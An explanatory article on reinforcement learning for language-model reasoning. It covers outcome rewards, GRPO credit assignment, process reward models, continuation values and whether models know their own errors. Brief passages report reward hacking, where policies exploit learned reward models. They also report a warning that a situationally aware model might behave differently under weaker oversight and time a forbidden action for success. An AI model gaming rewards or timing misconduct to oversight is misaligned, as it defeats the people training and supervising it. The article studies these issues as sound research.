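# Process rewards, critics and self-verification: what step-level feedback tells a model about its own errors

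## What does a reward on the final answer tell a model about its errors?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making the actions that led to good scores more likely. Developers have used it on large language models at scale since 2022, at first to align the models' replies with human preferences. For problems in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, many developers now use a simpler score called the *outcome reward*, which is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and one error anywhere in the chain can make the answer wrong, but the reward depends only on the final answer.

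### Policies, traces and episodes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the rule that turns the text so far into these probabilities is called the *policy*. Here the policy is the language model itself, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows in a table that matches each reinforcement learning term to its counterpart in text generation.

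A *step* is one move in the reasoning, such as a line of algebra, and it usually takes many tokens. The *trace* is all the reasoning text from one attempt. An *episode* is the whole attempt, from the prompt to the final answer and its reward. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives trace lengths of about 500 tokens for school-level word problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics.

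Training is *on-policy* when the traces come from the current version of the model, so the mistakes in the training data are the model's own. Each update changes the model and makes the existing traces slightly out of date, so developers take only a few update steps on each batch before sampling new traces. One to four steps is common, according to Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

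### The policy gradient

The aim of training is to raise the average reward over all the traces the model might write. Nobody can list all those traces, so the method needs a formula that a sample can estimate. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the derivation. The average reward is a sum over traces of probability times reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the gradient of the whole sum into an average over sampled traces. The log-probability of a trace is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Adding a token to a text is a deterministic operation, so the environment contributes nothing further. The result is the *policy gradient*:

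$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, J for the average reward, x for the problem, y_t for the token at position t, and π for the policy. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the weights to make this token more likely after the preceding text. A_t is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the token turned out than the policy's average choice at that point. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

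The simplest estimate of the advantage is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. Subtracting a baseline does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so applying the same push to every token, weighted by its probability, has no effect on average. Shen and colleagues use the same argument to drop any reward that arrived before a token, since the token cannot have influenced it. This makes no difference with an outcome reward, because the only reward arrives after the last token.

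### Eight attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at an algebra problem with a ten-step solution, and two succeed. In one of the failed attempts, the first five steps are sound, but at step 6 the model moves a term across the equals sign without changing its sign. It carries the error through the remaining steps and gets the wrong answer.

The commonest way to turn such results into advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often as large as the policy, to estimate a baseline for every token. GRPO dispenses with this network and uses the other attempts at the same problem instead. It takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

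$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. GRPO gives that number to every token of the attempt. In the attempt with the sign error, the faulty step 6 gets −0.58, and so do the five correct steps before it.

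Even when every token gets the same advantage, the update changes some tokens' scores more than others. The push on a token's own score at the model's output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the token already had, so the scores of routine tokens that the model was nearly certain of hardly change. The same is true of an error the model was confident about, such as a wrong sign in a calculation.

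Failed attempts often begin with correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, examined 3,000 incorrect attempts collected during training. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. To test whether these openings were worth keeping, they sampled 32 attempts at each of 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), cut each failed attempt off before its first error, and sampled 32 continuations from each remaining opening. This produced at least one correct solution for each of eight problems on which all 32 original attempts had failed. The larger number of tries may explain some of these successes, since 32 openings with 32 continuations each make 1,024, but many failed attempts do seem to have had openings that could have led to a correct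 solution.

Conversely, a trace can contain a false step and still end in the right answer, because two errors cancel or because the model guesses. GRPO then reinforces the false step at +1.73, along with the rest of the trace. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that a small model trained on outcome rewards had a much lower success rate on the 2024 AIME when solutions needed sound reasoning as well as a correct answer than when only the answer counted.

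### Why it works on average

Training with a reward on the final answer can still work, and the best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company DeepSeek trained the R1-Zero version with only rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format, and the model's accuracy rose during training. DeepSeek left out all learned reward models, including those that score steps, because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without doing the task better.

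Averaging explains this. Suppose all eight attempts at the algebra problem start with the same five steps, and four of them get the sign right at step 6. Two of those four reach the correct answer, and the other two make a mistake later.

| Attempts | Sign at step 6 | Final answer | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | correct | +1.73 |
| 2 | right | wrong | −0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | −0.58 |

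The four attempts with the right sign have an average advantage of +0.58, compared with −0.58 for the four with the wrong sign. The update therefore makes the right sign more likely, although the reward does not include a check on signs. The five shared steps receive 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58, which is zero apart from rounding. (The cancellation is exact only when the attempts are equally long, because GRPO's usual form also divides by the length of each attempt.) The sound opening gets no net penalty or credit, which seems fair because every attempt in the group began that way and the opening made no difference to the result.

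Over many episodes, the average reward after a given token approaches the probability that the policy succeeds from there, called the *continuation value*. The update favours tokens after which that probability is above average. Sound steps tend to lead to correct answers more often than unsound ones do, so they become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues for this view and proposes a measure that counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. This view is compatible with the gap that *Curing Miracle Steps* found, because training can make sound reasoning more frequent and still leave many correct answers that rest on bad reasoning.

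GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which distorts the advantages by giving more weight to problems on which nearly all attempts agree. A lone success in eight gets +2.65, while each success in an even split gets +1. Lambert describes a variant without this division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 on the algebra problem. With either formula, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

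### What one episode leaves open

We can infer little about any single attempt from the averaging argument. In the table, two attempts got the sign right and were penalised for it because of a later error. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) gives an even smaller example, in which a model correctly computes 5 × 4 = 20, then adds 3 and writes 24. The update makes both the correct 20 and the incorrect 24 less likely. Only other episodes can offset this, if there are enough of them.

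In reinforcement learning, the *credit assignment problem* is the difficulty of finding out which of many actions produced a delayed result. An outcome reward has two possible values, so one episode supplies at most one bit of information about correctness, however long the trace. An attempt gets the same −0.58 whether the model misreads the question in the first line, drops a sign at step 6 or copies the final number wrongly. The reward does not show where the error is, what type it is, or whether the model usually gets such a step right or nearly always gets it wrong. A careful reader could find the mistake in the trace, but GRPO's update does not use any such check.

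How much this matters depends on the length of the attempt. Zhang argues that uniform credit works tolerably on single reasoning traces, because few of the tokens are decisions, but breaks down when a model acts as an agent over many turns. In one set-up that Zhang cites, agents repairing software took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If such a task fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as the dozens of sensible actions after it. Liu and colleagues analyse an idealised tree of reasoning steps in which correct paths are rare. Under outcome rewards, the number of samples needed for training grows roughly as 2 to the power of the number of steps. When correct openings also earn a reward, it grows only about in proportion to the number of steps. Real problems are not such trees, and the second figure depends on finding the first error reliably, so the result is better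 evidence that rewarding correct openings helps than of how much it helps.

Zhang's survey counts 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a way to assign finer-grained credit. Such methods are still usually compared with the uniform advantage, which gives every token in a response the same credit. For example, *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (October 2026) compares its token weights with plain GRPO.

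Three remedies give feedback at a finer grain or of a different kind:

- A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to score the individual steps of a trace.
- A *critic* is a network, trained alongside the policy, that estimates from an unfinished trace how likely the policy is to reach a correct answer.
- A *self-verification reward* either rewards the model for judging its own solution correctly or uses that judgement to compute a reward.

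A process reward model (PRM) gives more detailed feedback than an outcome reward, but it can be less reliable. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that an outcome reward is hard to cheat as long as the program that checks the answer is trustworthy, while a PRM is a learned model that can be biased or badly calibrated and that a policy can learn to exploit.

### Why ask about self-knowledge?

Most work on these remedies aims to raise scores on reasoning problems. The feedback might also build a *self-model*, meaning information inside a model about its own behaviour, abilities or errors that it can use or report. A dropped sign at step 6 is an error in a single trace, but a self-model could include a general tendency, such as dropping signs whenever the model rearranges long equations. A model with this information could check those lines twice or warn the user.

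Current language models seem to have patchy knowledge of their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several of the leading models became more overconfident as they went along. The models' decisions about which tasks to take on were roughly rational given their estimates, so the bad decisions came mostly from overestimating their chances of success. Better information about their own failures ought to improve those estimates.

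A model's accurate estimate of its own chances of success could also do harm. AI safety researchers use the term *situational awareness* for a system's understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in, together with the ability to act on that understanding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts knowledge of one's own capabilities as part of it, and warns that a model with both this awareness and a capacity for deception might behave differently when it believes oversight is weaker. For example, a model that knew its chances could save a forbidden action for when it was likely to succeed.

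## Which facts about an error are facts about the model itself?

When a model makes a sign error at step 6, as in the algebra example, asking where it went wrong could mean asking which step is mathematically false, which step took away the model's chance of a correct answer, or what kind of mistake the model tends to make. These questions can have different answers, and the answer to the first does not depend on which model wrote the trace.

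A step has *local validity* if it is correct in itself, whoever wrote it. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first faulty step in solutions written by language models. The annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and missing justifications. Each solution had up to five annotators. The team dropped a solution if no three of them agreed, and dropped about 30% of solutions during annotation. Local validity can therefore be hard to judge, but knowing who wrote the step does not help.

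The continuation value, or chance of success from a given point, does depend on the model. It belongs to a *prefix*, which is the problem together with the trace up to a given step:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid s]$$

The value of a prefix s is the expected final reward R when the policy π continues from it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimate this value with *rollouts*, the usual method. They sample several continuations from the prefix and calculate the fraction that end correctly. A few rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the true value is 0.4, an estimate from eight rollouts has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 8) ≈ 0.17.

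### One wrong step, two models

In this invented example, two models each continue the same trace from two points, just before step 6 and just after it.

| | Value before step 6 | Value after step 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Model B, which rechecks signs | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.20 |

The step is equally invalid for both models, but their success rates differ because of what each model does next. Suppose a continuation that repairs the sign succeeds with probability 0.6, as before the error, and one that doesn't always fails. Then Model A repairs the sign in one out of twelve continuations (0.05 / 0.6), and Model B in two out of three (0.4 / 0.6). These repair rates are facts about the models that nobody could work out from the algebra.

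The change in the last column is the step's advantage under each policy. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this advantage nearly vanishes for very strong models, which can reach the answer from a good step or a bad one, and for very weak models, which fail from both.

Researchers disagree about whether this dependence on the policy is a fault. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as noise, because the correctness of a step should not vary with the model that continues from it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes PRMs, which should judge the current step, from value models, which predict future success. Setlur and colleagues would rather reward progress towards the answer, since a model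 may need trivial or even incorrect steps to find it. Xie and colleagues seem to be right if the aim is to check a proof, but the dependence on the policy is the useful part if the aim is to find out what a model could learn about itself.

Continuation values also show that some failures have no decisive step. Subhnil and colleagues treat a trace as unrecoverable from the point where its estimated value is at most 0.1 and stays that low at every later point they tested. By this rule, Model A's trace becomes unrecoverable at the sign error, provided its value stays low afterwards, while Model B's is still recoverable. They applied the rule to wrong answers from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. More than half of the wrong traces were unrecoverable before the model had written anything. Such a trace may well contain an invalid step, but the model already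 had almost no chance of success before taking it.

### Habits

A continuation value describes a model at one point in one problem. A model's habits are patterns across many problems, and we can write a habit of making errors as a rate:

$$h_\pi(c) = P(\text{step is invalid} \mid \pi \text{ wrote it in context } c)$$

The context c might be "rearranging an equation with more than four terms". Hypothetically, a model might make 12 sign errors in every 100 long rearrangements and only 1 in every 100 short ones. This difference is a fact about the model, and no single trace could reveal it. We could find it by tallying labels of local validity across enough of the model's own traces, even though each label is only a fact about mathematics.

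Continuation values are less suited to this job. A fall of 0.55 could come from a dropped sign or a misread question, so someone would also have to record the type of error. But continuation values do measure how often the model recovers, which the tally of errors leaves out.

A model can have a habit that it does not accurately predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that an outside model predicted another model's behaviour better than that model did when both read the same record of its past behaviour.

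### When validity and value come apart

Flawed solutions that still end in the right answer are common on hard problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found errors in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% for the harder MATH collection, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets that include Olympiad-level problems. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so current rates may be lower, but the rise with difficulty was consistent across the models.

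In some of these traces, the model may have repaired the error later. In others, the written steps may not have contributed to the answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes one such case, *shortcut reasoning*, in which a model guesses the answer directly from the question. The continuation value could then stay high through the faulty step. Rollouts would show that success was likely but not how the model achieved it, because a rollout that reaches the answer counts as a success even if its argument is invalid.

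The opposite case is a valid step that leads to a dead end. Suppose a model expands a product with many factors when it should have looked for a common one. The expansion is correct, but the model loses track of the terms and its chance of success drops. A valid step only adds a true statement, so the answer is still reachable in principle, and a solver that ignored the expansion would lose only the space it took up. The dead end exists only for a policy that fails to turn back or runs out of tokens. This is perhaps the clearest case in which a fall in value reflects the model and not the mathematics. A PRM that checks correctness should not mark the step down, and *Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) notes that standard PRMs often give good scores even to valid steps that the solution did not need.

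When a model later repairs an error, it is unclear how to label the steps in between. If a model calculates x = 2 when x should be 3, the next few lines may follow the rules of algebra and still be false. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling only the first error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) instead marks steps that build on the mistake as incorrect, and steps that correct it or start a sound new approach as correct. Under either scheme, the original error is still invalid after the repair, but the continuation value falls and then recovers. Subhnil and colleagues therefore assign each step the highest value reached at that step or later in the trace, so that a temporary dip does not count as a point of no return.

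Xie and colleagues go further in separating validity from value. They use a language model to find successful rollouts that explicitly correct the step being examined, and they count those rollouts as failures for that step. This is sensible for measuring validity. In the invented example, however, all the successes after step 6 come from repairs, so both models would score about zero, and the scores would no longer distinguish the model that checks its signs from the one that does not.

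### Grades of self-model

Researchers may know a fact about a model that the model itself can't use. Evidence for a self-model comes in several grades, and each needs a different kind of test.

The most basic grade is information that affects behaviour. Model B rechecks signs, but it might recheck every line as a general rule, which would need no information about its own weaknesses. Better evidence would be that it checks most often where it tends to make mistakes. Two models with different weaknesses should then check different lines when working on the same problems.

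Another grade is information that researchers can decode from the model's *hidden states*, which are the numbers the network computes internally at each token. They usually train a *probe*, a small classifier, to read one quantity from these states, such as whether the answer will be correct. The probe has to work on new problems and beat predictors that don't use the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe that reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both Qwen3 models. (AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so 0.5 is chance.) A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and the frequency of backtracking, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The hidden states improved the prediction, but by less than the 0.05 margin that the team had set in advance. Even a much better probe would not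 show that the model uses the information, because a probe can be trained to detect information that the model never uses.

What a model reports about itself needs to be compared with its actual behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes a dummy predictor in this comparison, which uses only the overall frequency of each outcome. If a change to the prompt alters a model's answers only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. The benchmark therefore gives credit only for accuracy above the dummy's. A model could still beat the dummy by using cues in the prompt or general knowledge of how language models behave.

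The most demanding grade is a report that rests on *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of itself that a model has and an outside observer with the same behavioural data would lack. The idea comes from the philosophy of mind, where people are often thought to know their own mental states in a way that nobody else can. The definition limits the observer to behavioural data because an observer who had the text and a copy of the model's weights could recompute all its hidden states.

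*Would this change your answer?* (2026) sets out the standard test. Researchers train one model to predict its own behaviour, train a second on identical data about the first, and check whether the first model predicts itself better than the second predicts it. Results from this and related tests are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* and *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no advantage, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) and *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found one.

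An advantage would not settle the matter either. A model may predict itself well simply because it resembles itself more than any other model does, an explanation that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses. The outside predictor should therefore be as similar to the target as possible. For a report to count as introspection, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires more than accuracy:

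- The report has to depend causally on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report.
- The influence must not run through the model's own output. A model that finds its sign error by rereading step 6 has done something useful, but any reader of the trace could have done the same.
- The model must have registered the state internally before describing it. The experiments offer only indirect evidence for this.

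These grades are not strictly ordered. A model might use information that it cannot put into words, and a probe might detect information that has no effect on what the model does. Success on one test is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Knowledge of the model or of the problem?

A model may not need self-knowledge to predict its own success. Suppose it correctly forecasts that it will solve 90% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. It could have done this by recognising which problems are hard, as an experienced teacher could.

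There is good evidence that models represent difficulty. A probe in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) predicted human difficulty ratings for competition problems with a rank correlation of 0.88. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict both difficulty to humans and the model's own success rate on the same set of competition problems. The correlations were 0.83 to 0.87 for difficulty to humans, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. The probes therefore read what people find hard from the model's hidden states more accurately than what the model itself finds hard.

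The difficulty of a problem for a model is distinct from its difficulty for humans. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a probe trained on a model's own results predicted its failures better than human difficulty ratings did. When they let the model reason for longer, its successes matched human difficulty less closely. These findings rule out the objection that the probe only detects how hard a problem is for humans. But a problem can also be hard for language models in general, and an outside model might recognise that equally well.

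Comparing the target model with an outside predictor can separate these possibilities. If both see the same questions and learn from the same record of the target model's successes, both can learn which questions are difficult. If the target model still predicts its own successes better, that would suggest it has some information of its own, although the worry about similarity still applies.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, from either its own hidden states or those of another model given the same question. Across all the questions, the target's own hidden states gave little or no advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could predict the target's success from signs of the other model's own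 success.

To remove this overlap, the team looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They kept the probes trained on the full data, because a probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to reverse the other model's result. On factual questions, the target's own hidden states had a small but fairly consistent advantage, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and perfect prediction, but they had no advantage on mathematics. The team thinks this is because factual recall depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on its structure.

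This result is discouraging for self-knowledge about reasoning, but limited. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the probes used the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model had written any reasoning. The experiment therefore tested whether a model starts a problem with private information about its chances of solving it, but not whether it has private information about an error it has just made partway through its reasoning.

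## How does a process reward model score a step, and what happens when a policy is trained on the scores?

Most process reward models (PRMs) are themselves language models. A PRM reads the problem and the trace, and at the end of each step it outputs a score, usually the probability it gives to a token that means "good". Developers train it on traces whose steps already have labels, using a standard loss for yes-or-no questions:

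$$L = -\sum_t \left[\, y_t \log s_t + (1 - y_t) \log (1 - s_t) \,\right]$$

Here y_t is the label of step t, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and s_t is the PRM's score. The loss is lowest when each score equals the probability that a step like this one is labeled good. The score therefore measures whatever the labels measure, which can be quite different for different sources of labels.

### Human labels

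The best-known set of human step labels comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). Labellers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from the MATH collection, and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct and reasonable. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that is technically valid but a poor idea. The labels therefore mainly measure whether each individual step is valid, and to a small extent whether it is useful. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

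The PRM learned from the step labels only up to the first error. For a correct solution, the step labels and a grade on the whole solution both indicate that every step is right, so the step labels add information only when a solution is wrong, by locating the first mistake. This made the comparison between the two kinds of supervision fair and saved the labellers work.

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, which gives the probability that all of them are correct. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60. The PRM used this score to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, and it chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. In a smaller experiment, the team replaced the human labellers with a large PRM so that they could keep the solutions the same and change only the type of label. The models trained on step labels again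 chose correct solutions more often than those trained on outcomes. These results show that step labels make a reward model better at judging finished solutions, but the team did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so they didn't test whether a policy learns more from such a reward model.

### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced expensive human labels with labels computed from rollouts. At each step of a solution, a separate model, the completer, wrote eight continuations. A "soft" label is the fraction of these that reach the correct answer. A "hard" label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. The team trained its process reward model on hard labels, mainly because these fit an ordinary language-model training pipeline.

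Both labels measure the completer's continuation value. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the completer was LLemma-7B, while the policies were LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. These policies were therefore trained on scores that estimated how well a different model would have done from the same point.

Hard labels can also mark an invalid step as good, because only one of the eight continuations has to succeed. If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability v, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 1 − (1 − v)⁸. In the earlier sign-error example, the value after the error was 0.05 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B, which rechecks signs. The invalid step would therefore be labeled "good" 34% of the time with Model A as the completer and 98% of the time with Model B. On very hard problems, a sound step can get a 0 because the completer fails from any prefix.

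In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point to both kinds of error and to the amount of computation required. Labelling a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step takes 80 extra attempts. In their experiments, collecting the data and training the PRM this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training a model to judge whole answers.

### Scores derived from outcome labels

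Yuan and colleagues proposed to get step scores from outcome labels alone. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built this idea into a training method called PRIME. It needs two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference model, stays frozen. The other, the implicit PRM, learns from outcomes. The reward for a token is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two copies give it:

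$$r_\phi(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The subscript φ marks the implicit PRM, and β is a constant, set to 0.05 in the experiments. The token rewards add up to a score for the whole attempt, which a logistic function turns into a predicted probability that the answer is correct. Training adjusts the implicit PRM to make its predictions match the answer checks, without using any step labels.

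After training, the implicit PRM gives tokens typical of correct solutions a higher probability than the reference model does. For example, if the PRM gives the right sign in a line of algebra a probability of 0.8 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the right sign scores 0.05 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) = +0.024 and the wrong sign scores 0.05 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.046.

The running total of these rewards is a kind of continuation value. Yuan and colleagues prove that the total q_t after t tokens satisfies

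$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\, e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t} \,\right]$$

where r_φ(y) is the score of the complete attempt and the average runs over the ways in which the reference model might finish it. The proof is short. The quantity inside the brackets is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the complete attempt. This ratio splits into a factor for the text so far and a factor for the continuation. When we average the second factor over the reference model's continuations, the reference probabilities cancel and leave the sum of the implicit PRM's probabilities for all continuations, which is 1. Only the factor for the text so far remains, and β times its logarithm is the running total.

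q_t is an exponential average of the outcome reward. It lies between the mean and the maximum, as Yuan and colleagues state in their second proposition, so their description of it as an exact expectation seems too strong. With β at 0.05, it can be close to the maximum. Suppose complete attempts score either +1 or −1. If half of the continuations score +1, the mean is 0 but q_t is 0.97. If only one in a hundred does, the mean is −0.98 and q_t is still 0.77. In cases like these, q_t depends more on whether the reference model could still succeed than on how often it would.

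The formula also holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the predicted outcome, but the prediction can be wrong. In PRIME, the reference model is the policy before reinforcement learning, so at best the scores describe what that earlier policy could still have achieved.

### Progress under another policy

Setlur and colleagues, who want to reward progress towards the answer, measure that progress with a separate policy called the *prover*. The effective reward for a step a taken at prefix s is

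$$Q^{\pi}(s, a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s, a)$$

The first term is the probability that the policy π succeeds after the step, which ordinary training on outcomes already estimates. The second, weighted by α, is how much the step changes the prover μ's probability of success.

The bonus comes from a separate prover because a bonus based on the policy's own progress would not change the direction of the policy's expected update. The policy's success probability after a step and its advantage at that step differ only by its value before the step, which acts as a baseline and drops out of the expected gradient. Adding a bonus of α times the policy's own advantage would therefore only make the expected update 1 + α times larger. Knowing the policy's exact continuation values could still make the updates less noisy.

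The prover's success rate needs to differ clearly between steps after which the policy's own success rates are close. Setlur and colleagues recommend a "best-of-K" prover, which runs the policy K times from the same point and succeeds if any attempt does. Suppose the policy would succeed with probability 0.20 after a good step and 0.05 after a bad one. With K = 4, the prover's success rates are 0.59 and 0.19, so the gap widens from 0.15 to 0.40. With K = 128, both rates are above 0.99 and the gap almost disappears.

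The policies and provers in the reinforcement learning experiments were fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A separate network learned to predict the prover's advantages, so the prover didn't have to run during training. The smaller prover worked best for both sizes of policy, even though the policies overtook it within a few updates. A weaker prover can evidently provide a useful contrast between steps, but its advantages measure how much each step helps a weaker model.

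### Labels from formal tools

For some tasks, a program can label the steps. A proof assistant such as Lean checks local validity, meaning whether each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it. There is no learned grader for the policy to fool. But the steps have to be in a formal language, and a model that translates ordinary reasoning into that language can make mistakes. A valid step may also do nothing to help prove the result.

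Planning problems allow two kinds of label. In a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks, one program can check whether a move is legal, and a planner can compute whether the goal is still reachable and in how many moves. The planner's result is the continuation value for a perfect solver. Model A and Model B would get identical labels for the same move, so the labels would not measure either model's ability to recover from a mistake.

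### A grader trained only on its verdicts

A *generative* PRM writes out its check of a solution before it labels any steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) train such a grader by reinforcement learning, using a method called TIPS. The grader reads a finished solution, writes its reasoning, labels each step 0 or 1, and then states whether the whole solution is correct. Its reward is 1 if that last verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then gives the same advantage to every token the grader wrote, including the step labels, which nobody has checked.

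Graders that check steps carefully should reach the right verdict more often, so training on verdicts should favour careful checking. Each step label is meant to record whether the step is valid given the steps before it, but nothing in the reward enforces this.

Fan and colleagues support the idea with a bound from information theory:

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

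The left side is the information that the grader's written reasoning Z contains about the true step labels Y, beyond what its internal representation R contained before it began writing. On the right, H(D | R) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome D. The formula subtracts H_b(P_e), the uncertainty corresponding to the grader's error rate, and H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain with perfect step labels. If both outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit), the grader is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and perfect step labels would leave 0.2 bits of uncertainty, then the reasoning must add at least 0.33 bits of information about the step labels.

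This is a weak guarantee. The outcome is binary, so the bound can't exceed 1 bit, while finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there isn't one, can take up to 3.5 bits. A grader could satisfy the bound by detecting that something in the solution is wrong without identifying the step.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only by outcome raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made for long reasoning from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first faulty step. The score is an F1, which combines accuracy on solutions that contain an error with accuracy on solutions that don't. The written reasoning seems essential. In an ablation on a related model, one pass through the data raised the score by 13.9 points with the reasoning and by 0.7 without it.

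The method can also fail in the way the bound allows. When Fan and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suspect that the model learned a shortcut to the verdict. Gains were smaller on records of agents using tools, averaging 2.5 to 5.4 points, perhaps because an agent can fail by leaving something out without taking a clearly wrong step.

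### Which scores locate the first error?

Fan and colleagues' ProcessBench results include PRMs built on the same base model from different labels.

| Source of the step scores | Base model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels (PRM800K) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.5 |
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28.9 |
| No training, only a prompt | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8 |
| Rollouts, with noisy labels cleaned up | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7 |
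| Log-ratio from outcome labels | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 41.5 |
| TIPS | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 77.7 |

On the older base model, the PRM trained on human labels scored nearly twice as high on ProcessBench as the one trained on rollouts. Part of this gap arises because ProcessBench tests whether each step is locally valid, which is not what rollouts estimate. On the newer base model, the model that was only asked to check the steps did slightly better than the PRM trained on cleaned-up rollouts, and far better than the log-ratio PRM.

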